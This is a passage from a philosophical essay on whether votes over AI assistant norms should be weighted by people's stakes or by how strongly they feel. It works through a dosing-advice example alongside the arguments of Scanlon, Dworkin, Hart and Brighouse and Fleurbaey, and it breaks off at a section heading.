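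Equal credits can't show how strongly people feel when there is only one norm to vote on, because nobody has any reason to save them. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that with one credit and one election, the system is equivalent to one person, one vote. In the dosing example, No would win by the original 55 to 45.

The campaigners could gain an advantage if the group votes on several norms. Suppose it also votes on eviction notices and job applications, and everyone has 100 credits. The campaigners spend everything on dosing and get 10 votes each, while everyone else cares equally about all three norms and casts about 5.8 votes on each. The no side now wins on dosing by about 381 to 260. Under the authority argument, the patients have no complaint about this result, since they chose to spread their credits. The welfare argument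 supports it much less, because the credits don't show how much anyone cares overall.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) asked 114 American users of generative AI to vote on how a model should interpret political videos, using a clip from a 2020 presidential debate as an example. After discussing the question with an AI and with one another, participants divided tokens among four options, such as providing more specific facts or analyzing the speakers' emotions. The researchers randomly assigned them to quadratic voting or to weighted voting, in which votes are proportional to tokens. In some groups everyone had the same number of tokens, and in others 20% of participants held 80% of the tokens.

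In all four groups, participants on average gave the largest share of their tokens to more specific facts and the next largest to emotions. Those with quadratic voting and equal tokens trusted the process more and worried less about unexpected outcomes. Yet average satisfaction was highest with quadratic voting and unequal tokens, at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 to 3.96 in the other groups.

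The experiment gives only weak support to the stability argument. Both voting methods let people put more tokens on what they cared about most, and no group used an ordinary ballot, so the results can't show whether recording intensity makes people more willing to accept a decision. Sharma and colleagues also didn't follow what people did after losing on something that mattered to them. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the vote.

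Equal credits also leave organized groups with an advantage. Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting, with or without a fixed budget. Suppose a campaigner would spend 100 credits on 10 votes about dosing, and a tenant would spend 100 on 10 votes about evictions. If they agree to cast 5 votes each on both norms, the totals are the same but each person spends only 50 credits. If they both spend all 100, each norm gets about 14 votes instead of 10. The campaigners already have the contacts to arrange such deals, while the patients may not know one another. Fake accounts have a similar effect, and *Toward Web 4.0* warns that AI agents can create them cheaply.

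## Should voice follow stakes?

One argument for counting stakes rather than strong feelings comes from a discussion of when people owe each other help. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat. The strength of the man's wish doesn't explain why anyone else should sacrifice for it. *Well-Being and Objectivity*, by Wisniewski, summarizes the view as holding that a stranger's claim on us depends on how urgent their needs are, not on how strongly they want something.

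Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it uses only their preferences, and objective otherwise. Almost every moral theory needs such a standard. Scanlon points out that even theories that don't aim for the greatest total well-being require comparing one person's benefits with another's sacrifices, unless they start from rights assumed to need no defense.

In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a similar pair of examples. If someone has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If the same person badly wants to climb Mount Kilimanjaro, other people have little or no reason to care whether that person reaches the top.

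These examples are persuasive, but it is hard to say why. Scanlon thinks we appear to use objective standards, but admits that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. We might say that hunger is urgent because others ought to relieve it, and that they ought to relieve it because it is urgent. A defender of intensity can also reply that anyone who cares about the man should care about what matters most to him. The monument example is good evidence of how most of us judge claims to help, but weaker evidence that we judge them correctly.

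### From help to influence

Extra voice is like help in that other people have to give something up to provide it. With equal votes, each of the 100 people in the dosing example has 1% of the vote. If the group weights votes by intensity, each campaigner's share rises to 3.75% and each of the 75 other users drops to about 0.4%. Those users can reasonably ask why they should give up more than half of their influence because the campaigners want something badly. Campaigners would keep their equal votes even if the group accepted this objection, just as the man is free to spend his own money on stone.

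The comparison is weaker as an argument for giving the patients extra votes. Hunger gives someone a claim to food, not to votes, and a group that knew what the patients needed could provide it without giving them more votes. If the hungry man did get extra votes because he was hungry, he could also use them to support the monument rather than to get food.

So to argue that people with urgent needs should have extra voice, we also have to assume that people with a lot at stake usually vote to protect it, and that a group can't protect them as well without their votes.

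### Equal respect

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue instead from the idea that institutions should respect people equally by giving their interests equal consideration. They hold that this supports the usual conclusion, an equal vote for everyone, only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, they think equal power disrespects the people with most to gain or lose, because it leaves them under the control of others who have little at stake.

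They add that a group can respect everyone equally but not very much. If a country decided every local question by a nationwide vote, every town would be treated the same, but none would have much control over its own affairs. Letting each town settle its own questions is just as equal and shows every town more respect.

Unequal votes could amount to a public ranking of people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey take this objection seriously when votes depend on moral competence, because they think a publicly low status would hurt people, and they also reject Mill's extra votes for the educated. Having fewer votes because of a low stake is less insulting, since the stake depends on the decision and not on the person's abilities. Someone with one vote on dosing could have nine on evictions. Berndt Rasmussen's *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013) cites experiments by Dimdins and colleagues suggesting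 that people will accept weighted votes when they think a decision affects the voters unequally. But they first have to agree on who is affected more, and the campaigners might not.

### Control over one's own life

The autonomy argument is clearest when a decision affects only one person, who should then make it alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain basic rights such as freedom of thought this way, because nobody else has a stake in what someone believes. When a decision affects several people, they think power should shift towards those with more at stake. Giving everybody equal power over everything would also make people equally autonomous, but each person would have little autonomy because the whole group would decide every question.

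Angell and Huseby illustrate the point with three people and three votes. The earlier table of norms has the same structure, since the patient, the tenant and the job applicant each have a stake of 9 in a different norm and 1 in each of the others. Suppose each wants a Yes only on the norm where their stake is 9. With equal votes, all three norms fail by 2 to 1, so each person loses the vote that matters most to them. If votes are weighted by stake, all three norms pass by 9 to 2.

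Angell and Huseby argue that concern for each person's autonomy supports giving them a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them. They find it hard to defend ignoring these effects, since someone would then have exactly the same say whether a decision threatened to ruin their life or would improve it imperceptibly. But they don't claim that a group should always maximize autonomy, because that could sometimes mean taking the vote away from a few people.

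The argument becomes weaker as groups get larger. Stake weights raise each patient's share of the votes on dosing from 1% to 5% (9 out of 180), so no single patient controls much. The ten patients' combined share rises by more, from 10% to 50%, which protects a patient who agrees with the other nine. But a patient who disagrees with them now faces 81 votes from people in a similar position, and has hardly more control over their own life than before.

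Giving people a say because they have high stakes can also conflict with autonomy. Robert Nozick objected that a rejected suitor may have an enormous stake in whom someone marries but has no right to a say. In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, Christiano (2024) defends a version of the proportionality principle and responds that some interests are protected, so people may pursue them without anyone's permission. Berndt Rasmussen suggests that a group could disregard a person's stake if votes based on it would threaten someone else's autonomy.

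Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle also excludes interests in harming others. A group deciding on AI norms would need this exclusion, because a fraudster could lose their whole income if assistants warned people about scams, and that shouldn't give them any votes. With these exceptions, only a legitimate stake gives someone extra voice, and the group needs a separate account of which stakes are legitimate.

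Christiano also appeals to how people treat those they know well: "This matters more to you [or for you], so you should decide." But a decision can matter more *to* one friend, who feels strongly about it, and more *for* another, whose life it will affect. People defer to friends for both reasons, so the habit doesn't show that stakes should count and intensity shouldn't.

### A theorem about weighted votes

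Brighouse and Fleurbaey's remaining argument is about outcomes. They prove that a stake-weighted vote between two options always picks the better one if everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests. The better option is the one with the higher total after applying f, the function that can make a given change count for more when the person affected is badly off.

As an example, let f be the square root, and suppose three people vote on whether to adopt option A.

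| Person | Level without A | Level with A | Raw change | Change in square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 16 | +15 | +3 |
| Two | 121 | 100 | −21 | −1 |
| Three | 121 | 100 | −21 | −1 |

Only person one gains from A, so it loses 2 to 1 with equal votes. It also loses, 42 to 15, if votes are proportional to the raw changes, but it wins 3 to 2 if they are proportional to the changes in square roots.

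Counting the votes proves this. Everyone who gains from A votes for it with weight equal to their gain, and everyone who loses votes against it with weight equal to their loss. A's margin is therefore the total gains minus the total losses, which equals the total with A minus the total without it. In the example, the square roots add up to 24 with A (4 + 10 + 10) and 23 without it (1 + 11 + 11), so A wins by one vote.

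The same property prevents cycles, a well-known problem with majority rule. With three options, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, so that every option loses to one of the others. Totals put the options in a single order, so stake-weighted votes on each pair can't form a cycle.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof also works if the group weights votes by intensities instead of stakes. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, the winner is then the option that satisfies more preference in total, which in the dosing example is No. A weighted vote maximizes whatever quantity the group uses as weights, so the theorem can't be used to choose between stakes and intensities. That choice depends on what makes an outcome good, which the group has to decide on other grounds.

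The choice of f raises the same issue on a smaller scale. In the three-person example, choosing A reduces the raw total from 243 to 216. Someone who values a gain equally whoever receives it will think the square-root weights led to the worse option.

Berndt Rasmussen extends the theorem to several other views of the common good by defining stakes differently for each. One view is that a group should bring as many people as possible above some minimum level of well-being. People who would cross that level get one vote each, and nobody else gets any. With the same options and effects, A wins if the minimum is 10, because only person one has a vote, and loses if the minimum is 110, because only the other two have votes.

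### How accurate the estimates must be

*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) studies how much a group can lose when voting ignores stakes. Its example is a proposal to allow taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to create more affordable housing. In the example, 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who would each gain 100 from a Yes, and 90% are homeowners, who would each gain 1 from a No. The proposal fails by 90 to 10, although a Yes would do more than ten times as much good in total. If each renter stood to gain 1,000, the group would lose far more, but the votes would be the same. Without information about stakes, ordinary voting methods therefore can't guarantee any limit on how much a group loses.

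The estimates don't have to be precise. In a stake-weighted vote, the proposal would pass as long as each renter's stake was above 9, so the estimate of 100 could be more than ten times too high without changing the result. Flanigan and colleagues prove a more general result for elections in which each person votes for their favorite option. If votes are weighted by stakes and there are five options, the best option is at most five times as good as the winner. Errors in the estimates weaken this guarantee only in proportion to their size. However, knowing people's stakes doesn't help most other voting methods that don't use randomness.

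Flanigan and colleagues' model also assumes away the central problem here. It derives both a person's stake and their ranking of the options from the same utilities, so people with more at stake automatically have stronger preferences. The results support using rough weights, but they can't show which weights to use when how strongly people feel doesn't match how much they have at stake.

Equal votes could sometimes produce a similar result without any estimates, if people with little at stake don't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40% minority with high stakes that wins because enough of the other 60% stay home. This works only if turnout follows stakes. In the dosing example, the campaigners outvote the patients by 15 to 10 even if all 75 of the other users stay home.

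### Tying stakes to a theory of justice

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a group needs a theory of justice to measure stakes, because the group has to compare how well different people's lives are going. They argue that if stakes were defined any other way, weighting votes by stakes would sometimes work against justice.

Angell and Huseby raise the objection that the weights might still work against justice. They imagine a badly off voter with a mistaken view of justice, who uses their extra votes to support a candidate who shares it. The candidate wins and makes the voter's life worse. Because the voter is now worse off, they get even more votes at the next election, which makes the candidate more likely to win again. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends stake weights by their results. Angell and Huseby largely avoid it because they defend the weights as a way of giving people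 control over their lives, and people can use that control badly.

Their other objection is that the weights depend on how much priority the worse-off should have, which voters disagree about and should settle together. If officials choose f before the vote, they impose one answer on everybody, including people who would have accepted it if asked. In the three-person example, officials who choose the square root have in effect chosen A.

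A natural reply is that somebody has to make contested choices before any vote, even one with equal weights, including where to draw the boundary of the electorate. Berndt Rasmussen describes a 2006 referendum in which about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a congestion tax. Fourteen surrounding municipalities, many of whose residents regularly drove into the city, held their own votes on roughly the same question, and about 60% of those voters opposed it. If all the votes had been combined, about 52.5% would have been against the tax.

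This reply shows that equal votes aren't neutral, but it doesn't show that choosing f is harmless. A group also can't avoid the problem by voting on how to define stakes, because it would need weights for that vote too. It can at least check whether the choice of f changes the result. In the dosing example, Yes wins even if the patients' stakes are much lower than 9, so people who disagree about how much priority the worse-off should have could often accept the same result.

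### Whether the rich would gain votes

People with property and investments in many places have interests in many decisions, so a rule that ties votes to stakes might give them more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note a historical basis for this worry in early voting systems, which excluded people without property partly because political decisions supposedly concerned only taxpayers. They also cite company votes in proportion to shares as an existing application of their principle.

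Angell and Huseby reply that money at stake is a poor measure of the strength of an interest. An investor may stand to gain from a new factory, but many more people may have an interest in protecting the environment, keeping a recreation area or finding affordable housing. They also hold that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. A small group of poor people about to lose a site important to their traditional way of life could therefore have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment.

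How well this works depends on how much less a dollar counts for the rich. Suppose we treat money as a rough measure of people's interests and use square roots again. Someone with $10,000 who would lose $1,900 has a stake of 10, and someone with $1 million has the same stake only if they would lose $19,900. But a millionaire who would lose half their money has a stake of about 293, while the person with $10,000 can't have a stake above 100 even by losing everything. A function that discounts the dollars of the rich more heavily would fix this. With logarithms, for example, losing half of one's money counts the same for everybody.

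Angell and Huseby therefore need something similar to what they criticize. They correctly say that a principle for distributing autonomy is not a theory of distributive justice, but someone still has to decide how much extra importance to give people with little autonomy, and voters may disagree about that too. They also concede that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people, on particular decisions and in total. Goodin and Tanasoca would prevent this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions.

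For many AI norms, wealth reduces a person's stake. Christiano points out that people with few resources have more at stake in any one transaction because they have less to fall back on. A patient who can pay to see a specialist doesn't need an assistant to explain dosing. Christiano adds that the person with less at stake usually has more bargaining power because they can more easily walk away. A business customer that could easily switch to a competitor may have more influence on an AI company than a patient with nowhere else to ask. If so, the people who depend most on the product have the least influence in the market, and stake-weighted votes would give them more.

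Investors are a harder case because someone with millions of dollars in an AI company could have more at stake in a norm than any patient, if the norm affects the share price. The group could use a steep function, or rule that financial returns shouldn't count in a decision about medical advice. The second solution is simpler, but it again requires the group to judge which stakes are legitimate.

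### People who vote against their own interests

The theorem assumes that everybody votes for the option that is better for them, but some people vote for the common good instead. Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect this to do no harm overall, and Berndt Rasmussen proves it for people who judge the common good correctly. When a self-interested voter starts voting for the common good, their vote either stays with the option that is best overall or moves to it. That option was already winning, so it still wins, however many people make the change.

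The proof doesn't cover people who vote for the good of their family, or for everyone's good except their own. For example, a patient might have a stake of 100 in a Yes while fifty neighbors each have a stake of 1 in a No. If the patient selflessly votes No, No wins by 150 to 0, although Yes would have done twice as much good.

It doesn't cover mistakes either. Berndt Rasmussen discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff in which 40% of voters would be better off with one option and 60% with another. The 40% vote for their own interests, while the 60% try to vote for the common good. A fifth of the 60% wrongly believe the first option serves the common good, so that option wins with 52% of the vote. Wolff blamed the mixture of motives, but Berndt Rasmussen shows the mixture would be harmless if nobody had made a mistake.

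Weighting votes by stake makes some voters' mistakes affect the result more than others'. A patient who votes the wrong way on dosing shifts nine votes, compared with one for a campaigner. If four of the ten patients wrongly vote No, the result changes from 125–55 for Yes to 91–89 for No.

Christiano gives a reason to expect fewer such mistakes from people with high stakes. They usually know their own interests better than others do, have an incentive to look after them, and can learn from getting them wrong. This is plausible for a choice of job or apartment, but a patient may learn much less from a rule about what an assistant won't say, because they never see the advice they missed. Another reason for caution is that Sears and colleagues found self-interest had little effect on Americans' political opinions, though they measured self-interest narrowly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that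 well-organized discussion before a vote would correct false beliefs about what each option would do. They don't think a group should worry about reasonably informed beliefs that still conflict.

### Why vote if the stakes are known?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group that knows everyone's stakes still needs a vote, because a stake shows how much the decision matters to a person but not which option is better for them. According to Berndt Rasmussen, a planner choosing the best option without a vote would need to know which option is better for each person, how much better it is, and how these differences compare between people. A planner who only sets voting weights doesn't need to know which option is better for each person, because the voters supply that information themselves.

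This argument is less convincing when a planner must work out the direction of a stake to estimate its size. The dosing example gives the patients a score of 9 by assuming that an explanation would help them. A planner who is confident of that for all ten patients already knows that Yes is the better option.

A vote is more useful when people with similar stakes would benefit from different options. Perhaps a few patients would misread an explanation and take too much. The planner knows the norm matters greatly to all ten, but not which of them it would hurt. If an explanation would help seven and hurt three, Yes is better by 98 to 82. If it would help six and hurt four, No is better by 91 to 89. The patients may know which group they are in when nobody else does.

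Brighouse and Fleurbaey also value voting for more than the information it provides. They think people have an interest in running their own lives and in having others recognize them as able to do so, and that democracy serves both interests. On this view, even a planner who knew the best option would wrong the patients by simply announcing it.

When four patients vote No, the ballots don't show whether they correctly judged that an explanation would hurt them or mistakenly rejected one that would help. In the first case the group has chosen the better option by two votes, and in the second it has chosen the worse one by seventy. To find out which, someone would have to look at the patients' lives, and might have to tell some of them that they were wrong about what was good for them.

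## Moral conviction and caring on behalf of others

If votes are weighted by stakes, each campaigner's vote in the dosing example counts a ninth as much as each patient's. The campaigners might reply that they never asked for anything for themselves. They think it is wrong or dangerous for an assistant to explain how to adjust a dose, and they don't see why that conviction should count for less because the advice goes to other people.

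### Wanting something and believing something

In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making*, Jones (1988) distinguishes intense wants from strong beliefs. People may prefer different policies because they want different things, or because they disagree about whether a policy would work or would be right. Jones accepts that the intensity of people's wants should ideally influence a decision, but questions whether the strength of their beliefs is relevant.

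Suppose two people object equally strongly to an AI giving dosing advice. One finds medical details upsetting, and the other believes the advice will cause overdoses. If the AI doesn't give the advice, the first person gets something they wanted, and we might think they benefit more the more they wanted it. The second person's objection depends on a factual claim, and how firmly they believe it doesn't affect whether it is true. If the advice would in fact prevent overdoses, withholding it is a mistake even by their own standards, however certain they are. Juries likewise give each juror one vote, whether that juror is certain of the defendant's guilt or only just persuaded.

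People with moral convictions usually treat them as judgments. They give reasons for them and expect to change their minds if the reasons turn out to be bad. Someone who thinks moral convictions are neither true nor false could still say that they are really a kind of want.

The term "strong belief" is also ambiguous, since it can mean high confidence or strong feeling. A campaigner may be certain that explanations cause overdoses, or may be only 60% sure but feel strongly because an overdose can kill. An intensity score of 9 could reflect either. In the second case, much of the feeling comes from how bad an overdose would be for a patient, which a group that weights votes by stake already counts as part of the patient's stake.

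Jones examines whether pressure groups, vote trading and systems that let voters distribute points can be criticized for failing to distinguish intense wants from strong beliefs. Jeffers (2022) raises a related objection to vote credits, based on the role of impartial moral judgments in democratic elections. Someone who spends more credits on dosing has fewer left for evictions. That makes sense for wants, because people often give up one thing to get another, but less sense for judgments, because someone who thinks two norms are unjust doesn't become less sure about one by thinking about the other.

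### When confidence is evidence

The best reply to Jones is that confident people may be more likely to be right. Suppose everyone in a group wants patients to be safe, and each person independently judges which of two equally likely answers is correct. If someone who is right 90% of the time picks an answer, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is correct. If someone who is right 60% of the time picks it, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and if five such people agree, the odds are about 7.6 to 1 (1.5 to the fifth power). The group should therefore follow the more reliable person against five of the others, but not against six. If people's confidence matches their accuracy, giving more weight to confident people makes good use of what the group knows.

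Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested whether pairs do better by going with their more confident member. In one experiment, 38 people judged which of two displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence. Koriat paired them up without letting them talk and, for each question, took the answer of whichever member was more confident. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate member of each pair.

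Koriat then analyzed judgments about which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, including many comparisons that most people get wrong. Where most people were right, the more confident member was right 86% of the time and the better member 82%. Where most people were wrong, the figures were 20% and 27%, and the less confident member did best, at 32%. People tended to be more confident when more of the others gave the same answer, although nobody had told them the others' answers. If two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

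So confidence is useful evidence when a question has a correct answer and most people's impressions of the subject are reliable. People also need to use the confidence scale in similar ways, and Koriat adjusted the ratings to keep habitually confident people from dominating. Their opinions should also be independent. If fifteen campaigners have all read the same alarming story, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same conclusion from fifteen separate investigations.

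These conditions are hard to check for moral questions. Koriat's tasks involved perception and general knowledge, with known answers. Whether an assistant ought to give medical advice has no known answer, so a group can't tell whether its shared impressions are reliable. It can investigate how often an assistant's explanations lead to overdoses, but then it can use that evidence directly instead of inferring the answer from how sure people are.

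Even well-founded confidence may not justify extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that better-informed people might have more power when all voters share the same interests. When interests differ, they think well-informed people should have extra influence only through discussion, because expertise doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. They consider this influence legitimate when voters reflect on publicly stated reasons and accept them, but not when it comes from charisma, threats or a group's organizational strength.

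A pharmacist among the campaigners, for example, could explain which drugs are most dangerous to adjust at home. With votes weighted by stake, Yes leads 125 to 55. If the pharmacist persuaded all 35 of the other users who support Yes, the vote would tie at 90 each, and persuading one patient as well would win it for No.

### Preferences about other people's lives

The campaigners could instead ask the group to count their conviction like any other preference. It would then be an external preference, meaning one about how other people live or are treated. Ronald Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. In one of his examples, some people want a swimming pool for their own use, and neighbors who don't swim support them. Counting the neighbors' preferences as well seems to count the swimmers' wishes twice.

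Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), develops the argument with the example of a woman named Sarah. Her community tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible, giving equally strong preferences equal weight no matter who holds them. But many people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count twice. If officials try to satisfy that wish too, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would, and people's preferences no longer have equal weight. Similarly, if officials try to satisfy a Nazi's wish that Jews should get less of what they want, Jews get less than they otherwise would. Dworkin thinks a theory based on weighing everyone's preferences equally contradicts itself if it also tries to satisfy preferences for weighing them unequally.

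In the dosing example, the result depends on whether external preferences count. Suppose 8 of each campaigner's 9 points of intensity concern how other people get medical advice, and only 1 concerns their own use of the assistant. No wins by 175 to 65 if all the points count, but Yes wins by 65 to 55 if the external ones are excluded.

The main criticism of Dworkin's argument comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's essay *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). Hart points out that the group counts each swimmer once and each neighbor once. Leaving out the neighbors would undercount them, which is presumably just as bad as double counting. Counting a hostile external preference, such as the campaigners' opposition to what most of the patients want, doesn't even appear to count anyone twice.

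Hart concludes that when an external preference is objectionable, it is because of its content, such as denying people freedom or respect, and not because it concerns other people. The support of heterosexual liberals may have been decisive when England legalized some homosexual relationships in 1967. Their preferences were external, but Hart doubts that counting them treated anyone unequally. Being outvoted by external preferences also doesn't always imply contempt. The message to the losers may just be "You and your supporters are too few", and a majority may even act out of concern for them. Many of the campaigners presumably do worry about the patients.

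Dworkin replies that Hart's point about undercounting would have some force if it concerned votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's success instead of their own has used up their vote, and could fairly complain if officials discarded it. But someone who reports an extra preference gains influence overall without losing any for their other preferences. Dworkin also accepts people voting for what they think is just, and considers this essential for a democracy to adopt foreign aid or conservation for later generations, but he objects to treating a conviction's popularity as a reason to act on it.

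I think this reply is right about voting, and it affects some voting rules more than others. A campaigner who uses an ordinary ballot or a fixed number of credits on the patients' behalf can't also use them for their own interests. On a rating scale like the one in OpenAI's survey, the campaigner can give a 10 to a norm that affects only other people and still give a 10 to everything that affects their own life. So Dworkin's argument is a reason not to multiply the campaigners' votes by nine, though not a reason to take those votes away.

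Dworkin's claim of a contradiction is less secure. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) suggests that if the Nazi's preference won an equal count, it would win because of the count, not because the Nazi theory was true. It also notes that the philosopher Joel Feinberg excludes moralistic preferences for a different reason, that laws based on them take away people's autonomy. Hart thinks some freedoms are too important in people's lives to depend on a count of any preferences, including personal ones. Both approaches would protect the patients because of what the norm does to their lives, which is much closer to an argument about stakes.

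### Whether a conviction can create a stake

A moral conviction could still entitle someone to more say if it gave them more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey include moral integrity among the things human rights protect, and a norm that makes people act against their conscience could damage that integrity.

A nurse might believe that assistants should never explain dosing, but work for an employer that will require nurses to approve the explanations if Yes wins. The nurse would then have to take part in something they consider wrong or risk losing their job. A colleague who doesn't object wouldn't have this problem, so the nurse's conviction creates a stake, and probably a larger one the more deeply they hold it. But extra votes are a clumsy way to protect that stake, because the employer could excuse the nurse from the task and patients could still get their explanations. The case for extra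 votes is stronger if the employer can't or won't do this.

Offense is usually easier to avoid. Dworkin notes that people can dislike encountering pornography on the way to the grocer without thinking badly of anyone who enjoys it, just as someone can accept neon lights in central London but hate them in a country village. In practice, though, such feelings are usually mixed with moral disapproval, and Dworkin doubts that anyone could separate the two. He would therefore allow limits on public display, such as special shopping areas and warning labels, as long as they do no serious damage to people who want the material. For a user who dislikes seeing medical details, an assistant could explain dosing only on request. The patients would lose almost nothing, so the user has little at stake in whether the group chooses Yes or No.

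A campaigner who never sees the explanations may still be distressed that other people read them. No setting can prevent this distress, and only denying the explanations to everyone would satisfy the campaigner. Dworkin would not count distress that comes from disapproving of how other people live, because people shouldn't lose a freedom just because others think their way of life is wrong. He could still consider the campaigners' evidence about overdoses, since he accepts that proof of serious harm, such as an increase in violent crime, could justify a restriction.

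A hedonist would still count the campaigners' distress, but it would have to be severe to change the result. With votes weighted by stake, No wins only if each campaigner's stake is above about 5.7, nearly two-thirds of each patient's. Some campaigners may be that upset. But if the group took their word for it, anyone could increase their official stake by expressing more outrage, and weighting votes by stake would start to resemble weighting them by intensity.

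### Speaking for people who can't vote

The strongest case for giving the campaigners extra say depends on other people's stakes. A parent may ask an assistant about a child's medicine, and a carer may ask on behalf of someone with severe dementia. Neither the child nor the person with dementia can cast an informed vote. If the group counts only voters, it treats these two as if they had nothing at stake.

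Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive their proportionality principle from a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. Respecting people's autonomy requires letting them represent themselves whenever possible. For those who can't, such as young children, future people and people with the most serious cognitive disabilities, a trustee should use their share of power. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of the person's interests. Someone who is partly competent would keep part of their share, and a trustee would use the rest.

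Brighouse and Fleurbaey would assess competence only by standards that a society can defend publicly. Age is an imperfect standard, but most children mature at similar ages, so an age limit carries no stigma. Above the threshold of competence, everyone represents themselves on equal terms. They also suspect that modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with milder cognitive disabilities, and they would protect most or all of these people's ordinary rights.

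A trustee would change the result of the dosing vote if the example also included eight people with severe dementia, each with a stake of 9. All eight would be harmed because their carers would misapply the assistant's explanations, so the trustee would cast 72 votes for No, which would then win by 127 to 125.

Those 72 votes come entirely from the eight people's stakes, so there would still be 72 if the campaigners had an intensity of 2 instead of 9, or if there were 1,500 of them instead of 15. The trustee also can't use the votes to express their own convictions. If the explanations would help five of the eight and harm three, a faithful trustee would cast 45 votes for Yes and 27 for No, and Yes would win by 170 to 82.

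The choice of trustee can therefore decide the result, and the people who care most aren't automatically chosen. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents are usually good judges of their own child's short-term interests, but not especially good judges of children's long-term political interests. On the main political issues, they would let the whole electorate represent children. They find the case for this even stronger with future people, since assuming that people without children don't care about later generations would be insulting and might even make it true.

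Sharing the votes out is also risky, because voters may use them for their own interests. Suppose the group divided the 72 votes equally among the original 100 people, and they all voted as they had before. Yes would win by about 157 to 95, even though it would harm all eight people the votes came from. For a small group with an unusual need, a trustee who knows them seems safer.

Strong feeling matters in choosing that trustee, because someone who cares about the eight people is more likely to find out what would help them. But a person can care intensely about a cause and know little about the people it affects. A nurse with an intensity of 4 who visits all eight every week would probably be a better trustee than a campaigner with an intensity of 9 who has never met them.

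### Objectors and advocates

How much say the campaigners should get depends on which of two descriptions fits them. Suppose they object to AI medical advice because they think only doctors should give it, and would vote No even if explanations made patients safer. Nobody is making them use the assistant or approve its answers, so their stake stays close to 1 unless losing would cause them serious distress. They should be free to argue their case, but strong conviction doesn't entitle them to extra votes.

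Suppose instead that they are advocates for patients who could be harmed, and would switch to Yes if good evidence showed that explanations prevented more overdoses than they caused. Some of them might then be suitable trustees for the eight people with dementia, if nobody better placed is available. They would still get no extra votes on behalf of the ten patients in the original example, who can vote for themselves, or on behalf of competent adults the organizers failed to include, such as the people Anthropic's 2023 consultation screened out. The organizers should let those adults take part.

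Many campaigners are probably part advocate and part objector, and offering extra votes to advocates would give objectors a reason to present themselves as advocates. A group could ask would-be trustees to say in advance what evidence would change their vote. A determined objector could still lie, but would find it harder to ignore that evidence later.

The ten patients are competent adults, though some advocates will say that they need a trustee too because they don't realize how dangerous it can be to adjust a dose. To vote on the patients' behalf against their wishes, these advocates would have to claim to know better than the patients what is good for them.

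## Is it paternalistic to judge other people's stakes?

Advocates who voted for the ten patients against their wishes would be overruling competent adults about their own lives. Weighting votes by stake is milder, because the patients still vote for themselves. But someone has to decide that the dosing norm is a 9 for a patient and a 1 for a campaigner, and the people who get those scores may disagree. Critics could state the charge of paternalism as an argument with three premises:

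1. To weight votes by stake, someone else has to judge how much a decision matters to each voter.
2. Whoever does this puts their own judgment of the voter's good in place of the voter's.
3. It is wrong to do that to competent adults.

It would follow that no group should weight votes by stake.

A group could try to avoid judging anyone by letting voters score themselves. If the campaigners then claimed a 9 each while everyone else was honest, No would win by 175 to 125. If everybody claimed a 9, all votes would be equal again. Someone has to check the claims or base the scores on a characteristic that is easy to verify. Angell argues for giving younger people more voting power, and an official needs only a date of birth to apply such a rule. Flanigan and colleagues mention two cases where a rough comparison is easy, wheelchair ramps for the people who rely on them and mask rules for people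 with weakened immune systems. Nobody has to examine an individual's life in these cases, but someone still has to judge how much the decision matters to a typical member of a group, and some members won't be typical.

### Interference for a person's own good

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that an act is paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and is done only to make them better off or to promote their interests or values.

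Campaigners who object to their scores clearly haven't consented, but it is harder to say whether a low score interferes with their liberty. Dworkin raises a similar doubt about a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with the child's liberty. A campaigner with a smaller share of the vote can still speak, organize and avoid the assistant. But many people think they have a claim to an equal vote, so the comparison isn't exact.

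Stake weights don't meet the condition about motive. Organizers give a campaigner a 1 to settle how much the campaigner's wishes should count against the patients', not to make the campaigner better off. Similarly, a triage nurse who sends someone with chest pain ahead of someone with a sprained ankle has judged both people's interests, and may disagree with the second person about how urgent the ankle is. This isn't paternalism, because the nurse isn't making that person wait for their own good.

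The dosing norm fits Dworkin's definition much better. If a group chooses No only because patients might misread an explanation, it withholds information from them for their own protection, whether or not they agree. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, because the rule also restricts people who would have understood the explanation and didn't need protection. In the example, equal votes lead to a No and stake weights lead to a Yes, so someone who dislikes paternalism has a reason to favor the weights.

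### A low opinion of someone's judgment

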